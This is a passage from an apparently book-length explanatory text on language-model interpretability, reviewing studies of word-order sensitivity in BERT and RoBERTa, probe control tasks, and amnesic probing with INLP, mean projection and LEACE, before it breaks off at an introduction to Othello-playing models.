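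In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) studied in more depth one task, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They made 100 shuffled versions of each pair, moving every word in both sentences out of its original place. The large version of RoBERTa labelled 90.6 per cent of the original pairs correctly. For 98.7 per cent of the pairs, it labelled at least one shuffled version correctly.

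That last figure means little, because a program guessing among three labels would almost certainly pick the right one at least once in 100 attempts. A more useful figure is that RoBERTa correctly labelled 70.7 per cent of the shuffled versions of pairs it had originally got right. Guessing would have given 33 per cent, and a model that treated each sentence as an unordered collection of words would have scored 100. So RoBERTa kept most of its answers, but shuffling changed nearly three in ten of them.

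In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) sorted the words of sentences alphabetically, reversed them, or shuffled them so that no two neighbouring words stayed together. On the same kind of inference task, the base version of RoBERTa repeated its original answer in 79.1 per cent of cases after sorting, 76.9 per cent after reversal and 79.4 per cent after shuffling. When they sorted "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" into a version beginning "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking", RoBERTa's probability for its answer fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

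Both groups also asked people to label altered sentences, and both comparisons probably exaggerate the difference between people and models. Gupta and colleagues found that crowd workers labelled 77 per cent of the original examples correctly and 35 per cent of the altered ones. But in some of the altered examples the researchers had deleted or replaced words, which is harder to undo than shuffling. The two experts in the study by Sinha and colleagues scored 58.1 and 37.8 per cent on 200 shuffled pairs. The researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so the model would have scored 100 per cent on them.

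### Absent, ignored or redundant

When a prediction stays the same after shuffling, there are three possible explanations:

- **Absent:** the hidden states don't encode the order of the words.
- **Ignored:** the hidden states encode the order, and the right answer depends on it, but the model's output does not.
- **Redundant:** the order is there, but the words alone are enough to settle the answer.

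A probe can help test the first explanation. According to Pham and colleagues, an earlier study found that the first three layers of pre-trained BERT encode word order. The information is therefore unlikely to have been missing altogether, although fine-tuning might have removed some of it.

Two retraining experiments also show that these networks can detect shuffled text when their training rewards it. Gupta and colleagues added an extra label, "invalid", and included altered sentences in the fine-tuning data. RoBERTa then recognised 97.1 per cent of the altered inference examples, while its accuracy on normal ones fell only from 87.3 to 85.4 per cent. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs. Afterwards, only 32.8 per cent of the original pairs had even one shuffled version that it labelled correctly, down from 98.4 per cent, and accuracy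 on normal text did not suffer. We would expect about a third if the model gave nearly all shuffled pairs the same label. These experiments show that the networks' design does not prevent them from detecting shuffled text, but they do not prove that the original classifiers encoded word order, because the retraining changed the models' weights.

Only examples in which word order decides the answer can show whether a model ignores the order or the order is merely redundant. Order seldom decides the answer for a film review, but it matters much more for duplicate questions, since "Is Oslo colder than Rome?" and "Is Rome colder than Oslo?" use the same words but have different meanings. The noun swaps come close to testing this. One changed "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" to "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" On the duplicate-question task, the classifiers kept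 their original label after a swap in 86.9 per cent of cases.

Half of those pairs were not duplicates to begin with, and swapping nouns would rarely make them duplicates, so keeping their label was correct. But even if all the changed answers came from the other half, the classifiers still labelled about 74 per cent of that half as duplicates after the swap. Some swaps are harmless ("cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats"), but it is hard to believe that three quarters of them were. On this task, the classifiers seem to have ignored differences in word order that should have mattered.

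A changed prediction can also be misleading. A model may get shuffled sentences wrong because they are unlike anything in its training data, rather than because it needed the original order. This slightly weakens the evidence from Ettinger's shuffled stories. It is less of a problem for the sentences that reverse the waitress and customer, because both versions are ordinary English.

### Pre-training on shuffled text

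The classifiers above were all pre-trained on normal text. In a second study, *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa models from scratch on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within every sentence. They then fine-tuned and tested these models on normal text.

On average, the shuffled models scored only 3.3 points lower than a model pre-trained on normal text. On the duplicate-question task, the gap was at most 0.3 points. PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Even there, the shuffled models reached 89.7 per cent, against 94.5 for the normal one. The average leaves out the grammaticality task, which uses a different score and had results that varied widely between training runs.

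For comparison, Sinha and colleagues pre-trained another model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so it could not learn which words tend to occur together. This model scored 18 points below the normal model on average. The researchers concluded that pre-training helps mostly by teaching a model which words occur together, and that word order adds little.

But the shuffled models could still have learned to use word order during fine-tuning. To check this, the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning text too and tested the models on normal sentences. Accuracy hardly fell on duplicate questions or on matching questions to passages, so word order was largely redundant for those tasks. It fell noticeably on the other tasks, especially grammaticality, RTE and PAWS, so the models needed word order for these and had learned much of it from a fairly small amount of normal text. The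 PAWS result also suggests why classifiers ignore word order on duplicate questions. A classifier learns to distinguish sentences with the same words but different meanings when its fine-tuning data contain many such pairs.

The study's probing results bear more directly on the difference between encoded and used information. Several probes tested for grammatical structure, including the dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef chopped the onion", both "chef" and "onion" depend on "chopped", which linguists call their head. The researchers also ran tests without a trained probe, in which they hid a word and checked whether the model gave the grammatical form a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. After "the boy with the keys", for example, "opens" should get a higher probability than "open".

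| Test | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: find each word's head | 87.0% | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| Probe: is the subject singular or plural? | 85.1% | 83.5% | 71.3% |
| Probe: are two neighbouring words swapped? | 81.8% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
| No probe: choose the verb form despite another noun in between | 91.2% | 59.0% | 65.4% |
| No probe: choose the grammatical word in constructed sentences | 88.1% | 70.7% | 50.1% |

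The model in the first row was pre-trained on random words rather than sentences, but a probe trained on its hidden states still found the right head for 80.1 per cent of words. Much of that score must come from what the probe learned from nearly 40,000 annotated sentences. Compared with this baseline, the normal model's 87.0 per cent is an advantage of about seven points.

On the verb test in the fourth row, the difference was 32 points. The model pre-trained on shuffled sentences did only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A probe could tell from its hidden states whether the subject was singular or plural almost as well as from the normal model's, but the model could not reliably choose the matching verb. The two tests used different sentences, and the verb test is harder because another noun stands between the subject and the verb. Even so, the results of the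 grammatical number probe alone would have suggested that the two models were nearly equal. A third test without a probe, based on nonsensical but grammatical sentences, found no real difference between the models (68.7 and 68.1 per cent), though scores on that test varied by more than ten points between training runs.

### How shuffled models still learn about order

In a reply, *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined the same models and found that shuffling the training text had not removed all its information about word order.

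RoBERTa learns a vector for each position in the text and adds it to the vector of the token in that position. Without these position vectors, it could not distinguish different orders of the same tokens. The researchers fed the models normal sentences and trained a linear classifier to predict which of two words came first, using only the words' hidden states in the last layer. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80.4 per cent of the time for the normal model, 71.8 per cent for the one pre-trained on shuffled sentences, and 50.2 per cent, no better than guessing, for a model without position vectors.

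It may seem odd that a model could learn anything useful about positions from shuffled text. Ravishankar and colleagues found several ways in which it could:

- Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. The pieces of a long word therefore stayed together in the right order, which taught the model that neighbouring positions are related.
- In a short sentence, a random shuffle often leaves some of the original neighbours side by side.
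- Some words occur mostly in short sentences and others in long ones. "Thank", for example, often appears in brief set phrases. This creates a weak link between a word and its likely positions.

They checked these explanations by training much smaller models. When they shuffled the tokens after splitting the words, the position vectors still showed a pattern, but a weaker one. The pattern disappeared when they drew the tokens at random from the whole corpus, which also broke the link between words and sentence length.

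These results show that the shuffled models had some information about word order, but not that they had learned normal English grammar. Encoding which of two words comes first requires much less than encoding which one is the subject, and the poor results on verb forms still stand. Probes also recovered links between adjacent words almost as well from a shuffled model as from the normal one, but did worse on links between words farther apart.

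They also argued that GLUE is a poor test of whether order matters. On six harder tasks, the model pre-trained on shuffled sentences scored on average 8.1 points below the normal one, even after fine-tuning on normal text. One of these tasks asks what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". To work out that "he" is Sid, a reader has to know who explained the theory to whom. The normal model scored 73.5 per cent on this task and the shuffled one 62.9, about the same as the model without position vectors (63.1).

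The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Sinha and colleagues had shown that their shuffled models were bad at agreement and had called for harder tests. The reply shows that such tests exist and that models trained on shuffled text can still get some information about word order. The results of both papers are compatible with the view that word order was redundant for much of GLUE.

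### "The onion chopped the chef"

Redundancy is common in ordinary language, too. Most people can guess who chopped what from the words "chopped", "chef" and "onion" alone. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*, argue that this redundancy explains much of the apparent insensitivity to word order. If most test sentences describe expected events, the average result is weak evidence of whether a model can use word order when the words alone are not enough.

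They trained probes to tell subjects from objects in the hidden states of BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that reads from left to right. Each probe was a small neural network trained on 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary sentences. They trained one probe for each layer and another for the fixed vector that each word has before the first layer. If the fixed-vector probe classified a noun correctly, the researchers counted the noun as typical of its role, such as "chef" for subjects and "onion" for objects.

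For typical nouns, the probes were accurate in every layer. For untypical ones, such as an object that is a person, they were usually wrong in the early layers and became accurate only in the later ones. This is because the early layers mostly encoded what kind of noun a word was, not its grammatical role. Typical nouns are much more common, so the average over all nouns was high in every layer. A researcher who looked only at that average would have wrongly concluded that BERT encodes grammatical role from the beginning.

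To isolate word order, the researchers swapped subjects and objects in real sentences, producing sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". The two versions contain the same words, so any difference between their hidden states must come from word order. In the later layers, the probes correctly classified the same noun as an object in one version and a subject in the other.

A probe could pass this test by learning only that subjects tend to come early in a sentence. The researchers therefore trained and tested other probes on sentences in which they had moved words by no more than two places, which keeps each word's rough position but breaks up the grammar. These probes did no better than chance on untypical nouns, so the later layers had evidently encoded something more specific than a word's rough position.

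The experiment shows that word order changes the later hidden states in a way that reflects grammatical role. It does not show that BERT's predictions depend on this change, because Papadimitriou and colleagues neither changed the hidden states nor measured the model's output. Ettinger's reversed role sentences provide some of the missing evidence, because the order of the nouns did affect BERT's output. But the effect was often tiny, so a clear difference in the hidden states need not produce a large difference in the prediction.

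Word order can be redundant even for BERT's pre-training task, predicting missing words. This is hard to measure in English because nobody knows the true probability of each missing word. In *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) used an artificial language whose rules have known probabilities. They calculated how likely each word was to fill a gap, first given the other words in order and then given the same words without their order. The two sets of probabilities were close when one word was missing and grew further apart as the number of missing words increased.

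They then trained two BERT models on the language, one with position vectors and one without. The two performed about equally well when one word was missing, but the lead of the model with position vectors grew as more words were hidden. Most cloze tests hide only one word, so they may make models look less dependent on order than they are. This evidence is only suggestive, because the artificial language is much simpler than English and has a fixed word order. Even in English, order can matter when only one word is missing, as in the example of the waitress and the customer.

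### Syntax probes and grammatical performance

If probes measured the syntax that models use, models with better probe scores should also make better grammatical choices. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 open models, from a 14-million-parameter version of ELECTRA to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

They used three probes that reconstruct a sentence's dependency tree. The best known, by Hewitt and Manning, learns to transform the hidden states so that the distance between two words reflects the number of links between them in the tree. In "The chef chopped the onion", "chef" is one link from "chopped" and two from "onion". The researchers then build the tree that connects all the words with the shortest total distance and count how many of the correct links it contains. The second probe works similarly but with a stricter mathematical constraint.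 The third predicts each word's head directly.

They measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair are almost identical, but only one is acceptable English. A model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

Across the 32 models, scores on the Hewitt and Manning probe accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, which was not statistically significant. Scores on the probe that predicts heads accounted for none. In separate analyses of 13 areas of grammar, the only significant relationship was for words like "herself", which must match the person they refer to, and it appeared with only two of the three probes.

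Even that result may be a coincidence. As a control, Agarwal and colleagues trained a fourth probe to recover word similarities computed by an older system, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. Those similarities don't depend on sentence structure, yet the probe's scores predicted how well models handled irregular word forms. With so many combinations of probes and grammatical topics, a few strong correlations are likely to appear by chance.

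A whole tree contains many links that are irrelevant to a given pair of sentences, so the researchers also examined the one link that should matter most, such as the link between a verb and the subject it must agree with. In four difficult sets, they checked whether the probe found this link in the same sentences that the model got right. In three of the sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60 per cent of the time for most models. If a model gets half the pairs right, two unrelated outcomes would be expected to match 50 per cent of the time.

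Another test compared each model's probe scores on the pairs it got right with its scores on the pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose probe scores were significantly higher on the pairs they got right.

This is good evidence against using such probes to rank models by their grammatical ability, but weaker evidence about whether the models use syntax. Most of the models did well on BLiMP, so there was little variation in their scores to predict. The probes also detect only one kind of tree, designed by linguists, and a model could use grammatical structure in some other form. Agarwal and colleagues did not change any hidden states, so they could not test whether the links the probes found affected the models' choices.

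## Erasing grammar from BERT: which encoded properties its word predictions need

Agarwal and colleagues compared probe scores with grammatical performance. A more direct way to test whether a model uses a property is to erase it from the hidden states and check whether the model gets worse at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues did this with six linguistic properties in BERT. Two other studies had already shown why a probe's accuracy could not settle that question.

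### Probes that learn arbitrary labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measured how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always have tag 12. A probe can only get these tags right by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

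| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

They called the difference selectivity, which is not the same as the selectivity of an intervention. The large neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags, but by more than 20 on the random ones. In a harder task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on. For the control, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a rule that attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A neural network scored 93.0 per cent on these rules and 92.3 per cent on the real links.

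The control also reversed the ranking of two layers in ELMo. A linear probe identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second (97.2 and 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher for the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which is closer to the input. The probe could then do well by memorising each word's usual part of speech, such as noun for "dog".

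*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control's assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. It reports that its own probe got 74.5 per cent of random tags right, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests in the paper pointed the other way. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed instead measuring how much information it takes to transmit both the probe and the labels. A probe that memorises a lot takes more information to transmit, even if it is accurate. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as a baseline in 2026.

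### Properties that the training task did not require

A selective probe is good evidence that a model encodes a property, but the model may not use that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then checked whether the models encoded it anyway.

The task was inference between two sentences, as in the tests with shuffled words. Of 392,702 training pairs, the researchers kept the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose an answer. They trained models on these pairs and, for comparison, other models on the same number of ordinary pairs. They did the same for sentences with singular subjects and for sentences with singular objects.

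The table shows how accurately probes recovered each property from one of these models, a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on pairs where the property never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

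The probe cannot have achieved these scores by memorising words, because the verbs and nouns that carried the property in its test sentences did not appear in its training sentences. Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which an earlier system had learned from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained models on the full collection starting from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent on tense, but only from 76.5 to 67.7 per cent on the number of the subject and from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent on the number of the object. Even then, the models for which tense was useless encoded it about as well as the others.

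In an artificial version of the task, the model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it far more often than chance. Smaller networks encoded less of this irrelevant information.

These models are much simpler than BERT. One of them adds up the vectors of the words, so the difference between "walk" and "walked" carries over into the sum unless training removes it. Ravichander and colleagues also did not change tense inside a model. They showed that tense was not useful for the training task, but the model's answers could still have depended on it. Their method is hard to apply to BERT's pre-training, because almost any grammatical property could help predict some missing word.

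### Amnesic probing step by step

Elazar and colleagues therefore left the training alone and removed the property afterwards. Their method, amnesic probing, works as follows:

1. Run BERT on labelled text and save the hidden states of the last layer.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the property from these states.
3. Remove the directions that the probe uses from every state.
4. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a probe scores no more than one percentage point above always guessing the most common label.
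5. Pass the remaining states to BERT's output step and measure how often its top word is correct.

The erasure in steps 2 to 4 is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues developed it in *Null It Out* (2020) to remove attributes such as gender from representations.

A single projection is easy to work out by hand. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, (a, b), and the probe calls a word a noun if 0.6a + 0.8b is above zero. Let "dog" have the state (2, 1) and "ran" the state (1, −2). Their scores are 2 and −1, so the probe gets both right. To remove the direction (0.6, 0.8), we subtract the score times the direction:

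"dog": (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

"ran": (1, −2) − (−1) × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

Both new states have a score of 0, so this probe can no longer tell them apart. But the states still differ, because "ran" is now twice as far from zero as "dog". If verbs generally end up farther from zero than nouns, a new probe can use that difference. A second projection would remove it too, but would turn both states into (0, 0) and destroy everything else they contained. BERT's states have 768 numbers, so much more would remain after two projections, but each projection still removes some information.

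Stopping after one round would leave the erasure incomplete. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed a single direction in small models and found that a new probe recovered the original accuracy.

The probe has one direction for each label. There are 41 dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, so 18 rounds removed 738 directions. Removing that many could ruin the predictions regardless of what the directions encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated each test, removing the same number of random directions instead. In another control, they attached the correct label to each erased state as 32 extra numbers and retrained the output step. If accuracy recovered, the erasure had probably removed little besides the property.

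### What BERT's output needed

The first experiment used the smaller BERT and left the word to be predicted in the input, so the model only had to reproduce it. BERT got 94.1 per cent of words right in the text used for the first three properties and 94.0 per cent in the text used for the others.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
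|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is encoded but not used. Probes beat guessing by about 25 points at finding both the starts and ends of phrases, but erasing this information slightly raised BERT's prediction accuracy. In contrast, erasing the 12 parts of speech cut accuracy by about 32 points, while removing random directions cut it by less than 5.

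Named entities show the opposite mismatch between probing and use. The probe for entity labels beat guessing by only about 7 points, much less than the probe for phrase boundaries did, but erasing the entity information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 11 points.

When the researchers gave the labels back, accuracy rose to 96 or 97 per cent for the last four properties in the table, 92.7 per cent for the 45 tags, and 73.8 per cent for dependency labels. BERT scored about 97 or 98 per cent when they added the labels to intact states, which is the fair comparison. So erasing dependency labels had also destroyed a lot of other information. The recovered scores may slightly overstate the effect of the labels, because some of the improvement could come from retraining the output step.

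### When the word is hidden

In pre-training, BERT mainly learned to infer masked words from their context, not to reproduce visible ones. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the word masked.

| Property | Original word accuracy | After erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 57.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
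| Part of speech, 12 tags | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Named entities | 57.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

Here, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 for erasing random directions. BERT's output for masked words therefore depends on phrase boundaries, but only slightly.

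The result for dependency labels doesn't show whether BERT's word predictions depend on grammar. INLP removed 820 directions, more than the 768 numbers in the state, and removing random directions instead gave exactly the same accuracy. The removal probably erased the states entirely, leaving BERT to predict the same common word every time.

Part of speech mattered mostly for short grammatical words. After the researchers erased the 12 tags, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 16.6 per cent on determiners such as "the" and from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent on conjunctions such as "and". BERT now predicted "rotate" where it had predicted "and", and "final" where it had predicted "a". On nouns, accuracy fell only from 42.9 to 34.3 per cent. The difference makes sense because English has few determiners and conjunctions. "And" is a good guess for a missing conjunction, whereas a missing noun could be any of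 thousands of words.

Elazar and colleagues also erased one distinction at a time. Erasing the distinction between determiners and all other words lowered overall accuracy from 57.0 to 51.0 per cent, while erasing the one between nouns and other words lowered it only to 55.8 per cent. An average over all parts of speech therefore hides large differences between them.

### Erasing one layer at a time

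All these results concern the last layer, which is followed only by the output step. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them by the last one. To check, the researchers erased each property from one layer and let the remaining layers run as usual.

With masked words, erasing information about where phrases start had the largest effect in layers 5 and 7, and erasing information about where they end had the largest effect in layer 6. The loss for phrase starts was small, but it is consistent with BERT using phrase boundaries in its middle layers, which the test of the last layer could not have detected.

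For the 12 parts of speech, the most important layers were layer 12 and those around layer 3. Probes, however, could read part of speech accurately only in the last few layers. When the word was visible, the most important layer was the 11th, where erasure caused a 41-point drop, although probes could read part of speech with more than 80 per cent accuracy in every layer. Tenney and colleagues had placed part of speech early in BERT because probes find it most easily there. The two methods measure different things, and Tenney and colleagues studied the larger BERT, so the results are not in direct conflict. But a researcher who relied on probes to find the layer in which BERT uses part of speech would have picked the wrong one.

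Later layers can also restore information erased from an earlier one. With the word visible, Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers after it. These probes scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The erased states presumably still identified the word, so later layers could recover its part of speech. If an early erasure does little harm to BERT's word predictions, they may therefore still depend on the erased property, because later layers can rebuild it.

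### How far the first results can be trusted

Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's accuracy on a property is unrelated to that property's importance. They reported a rank correlation of about 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. But with only six properties, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test would have missed even a strong relationship.

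The comparison also used raw accuracy, which ranks named entities first even though they are easy to guess. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beat guessing raises the correlation with the loss of word accuracy to 0.77. This correlation isn't significant either, and it is inflated because properties with more labels lost more directions. The phrase boundaries still show that a decodable property can be unimportant to the output, but not that probe scores are uninformative about importance.

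A more serious problem is how much the erasure damaged BERT. Erasing dependency labels reduced word-prediction accuracy to 7.1 per cent, and removing random directions reduced it to 12.3 per cent, so most of the loss would have occurred whatever the directions encoded. The 738 erased directions overlap, so BERT lost fewer than 738 of its 768 dimensions, but still most of them. In a later replication, removing 779 directions reduced the number of independent dimensions in the test data from 739 to 110.

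Random directions are also an imperfect control, because a probe's directions can contain other information that the model needs. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can give weight to another feature even when the property alone would let it classify every example correctly. This happens if the other feature correlates with the property in the examples closest to the probe's dividing line.

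Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts a person's profession and ignores gender. Let a state be (profession, gender), and suppose the gender probe has learned the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Two people with the same profession have the states (1, 3) and (1, −3). Projecting out the probe's direction changes these to (−0.8, 0.6) and (2.08, −1.56). The classifier's profession value, which was 1 for both people, is now −0.8 for one and 2.08 for the other. Erasing gender has caused a mistake, although the classifier never used gender. Kumar and colleagues name amnesic probing as a method under which this mistake would wrongly count as evidence of use. They observed the same kind of damage in experiments on several text-classification datasets, and it grew with the correlation between the property and the task.

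### Gentler ways to erase

Since 2022, researchers have been able to erase a property with far fewer projections. The simplest method is mean projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022). Suppose the average state is (3, 1) for nouns and (1, 1) for all other words. The difference between the averages is (2, 0), so the method sets the first number in every state to zero. Both averages become (0, 1), which leaves little information that a linear probe can use to separate nouns from other words.

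INLP needs many rounds because its probe depends mainly on the examples near the border between two groups, while mean projection uses the groups' averages, which take all examples into account. Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed gender from word vectors with one mean projection, whereas INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds. When they added random projections after the mean projection, they reproduced INLP's other effects on the vectors, which suggests that INLP's later rounds remove more or less arbitrary directions. The weakness of mean projection is that a few extreme examples can shift an average and therefore change which direction is removed.

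*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) justified targeting averages by proving that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average state is the same for every label. Its method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the states, measured by average squared distance. It rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the part that correlates with the labels, and undoes the rescaling.

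The guarantee applies only to linear probes. A non-linear probe may still find the property, and BERT's later layers are themselves non-linear. The guarantee also covers only a probe's average error. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score may still rank pairs of examples better than chance.

### Which findings survive

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated three of the six experiments with all three methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). The table gives BERT's word accuracy after erasure, then its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. The word being predicted was not masked, and accuracy before erasure was 94.1 per cent.

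| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7%, random 4.7% | 79.5%, random 94.0% | 86.8%, random 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6%, random 4.9% | 65.4%, random 93.9% | 71.0%, random 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0%, random 90.2% | 86.9%, random 94.1% | 90.2%, random 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions damaged BERT's word predictions more than erasing dependency labels or the 45 tags did, so these two results are not evidence that the predictions use either property. For the 45 tags, this reverses the original finding. INLP needed more rounds this time and removed 765 directions instead of 585, and removing that many random directions also ruined the predictions. The conclusion about the 45 tags is therefore unreliable, because it depends on how many rounds INLP takes.

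The newer methods removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions, and removing that many random directions had almost no effect. Erasing the properties still reduced accuracy in every case, including with masked words. The claim that BERT's output depends on part of speech and dependency labels therefore still holds, and for dependency labels it now has support that the original experiment could not provide.

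The newer methods find much smaller effects. Erasing dependency labels lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points instead of 87. Erasing the 45 tags lowers it by 23 to 29 points instead of 82, and erasing the 12 tags by 4 to 7 instead of 32. The 45 tags now matter more than dependency labels. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the labels back, accuracy returned to almost 97 per cent for all three properties with either of the newer methods. They ran each experiment only once, but most of the gaps between erasure and random removal are too large for this to matter. The 4-point loss for the 12 tags with LEACE is less certain.

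The finding that accuracy falls most on short grammatical words was also partly replicated. Mean projection cut accuracy by 68 points on determiners and 80 on conjunctions, but had no effect on verbs or particles. Particles had been among the worst affected in the original study. These figures seem to come from very few words, since every score for conjunctions is a multiple of 20 per cent.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data for named entities and phrase boundaries, so nobody has confirmed those results with the newer methods in this comparison. Even so, INLP's faults give the least reason to doubt the phrase-boundary result. INLP probably removed more than it needed to, which can make an unused property look used, but the predictions stayed just as good. BERT's output could still rely on traces of phrase boundaries that a linear probe cannot find. The result for named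 entities is less certain, because its 11-point loss could shrink as much as the other losses did.

Belrose and colleagues found independent support for the result about layers when they erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, again with the word visible. LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect in layer 11, the layer Elazar and colleagues had identified. In the same experiment, INLP had its largest effect in layer 6, but it removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, so that peak may reflect general damage to the representations.

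Even a perfect linear erasure of part of speech removes other information too. To make the averages equal, LEACE has to change every feature that correlates with the labels, including features that identify particular words. "The" makes up a large share of all determiners, so removing what determiners have in common also removes much of what identifies "the". Some of the loss on determiners may therefore come from damage to the word's identity, especially when the word is visible and BERT only has to reproduce it. This is less of a concern when the word is masked, and LEACE still reduced accuracy there from 57.0 to 37.6 per cent for the 45 tags. None of these studies of BERT used SPLINCE, a later method described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that removes a property while preserving the correlation between the states and the labels of the main task.

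Because LEACE changes so little, Belrose and colleagues could also erase part of speech from every layer of a model at once, which prevents later layers from rebuilding it in linear form. They tested this on Meta's LLaMA and on Pythia, a family of open models, by measuring how many bits it took to encode each byte of text, where fewer bits mean better predictions. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, erasing part of speech raised the number from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so the measured importance of part of speech again depended heavily on the method.

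The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, went from 0.62 to 3.20. A program that uses only the frequency of each word would need 2.66. A model that had lost only part of speech should still match that program, so even LEACE must have disrupted something else when Belrose and colleagues applied it to every layer. The LLaMA models stayed well below the corresponding figure of 2.90, so they are better evidence that larger models also use part of speech to predict words.

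## Othello boards and nested brackets: small models whose correct internal state is known

When researchers erase part-of-speech information from BERT, they can measure how much worse its predictions become, but they can't say which words it should predict instead, because nobody has a complete list of what determines a missing word in English. For a board game or a string of brackets, a short program can compute everything a correct prediction depends on. Researchers can therefore train a small model on the task, change one fact in its hidden states, and work out exactly what the model should output if it uses that fact.

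### Predicting moves without seeing the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs already on the board, which may have changed several times.

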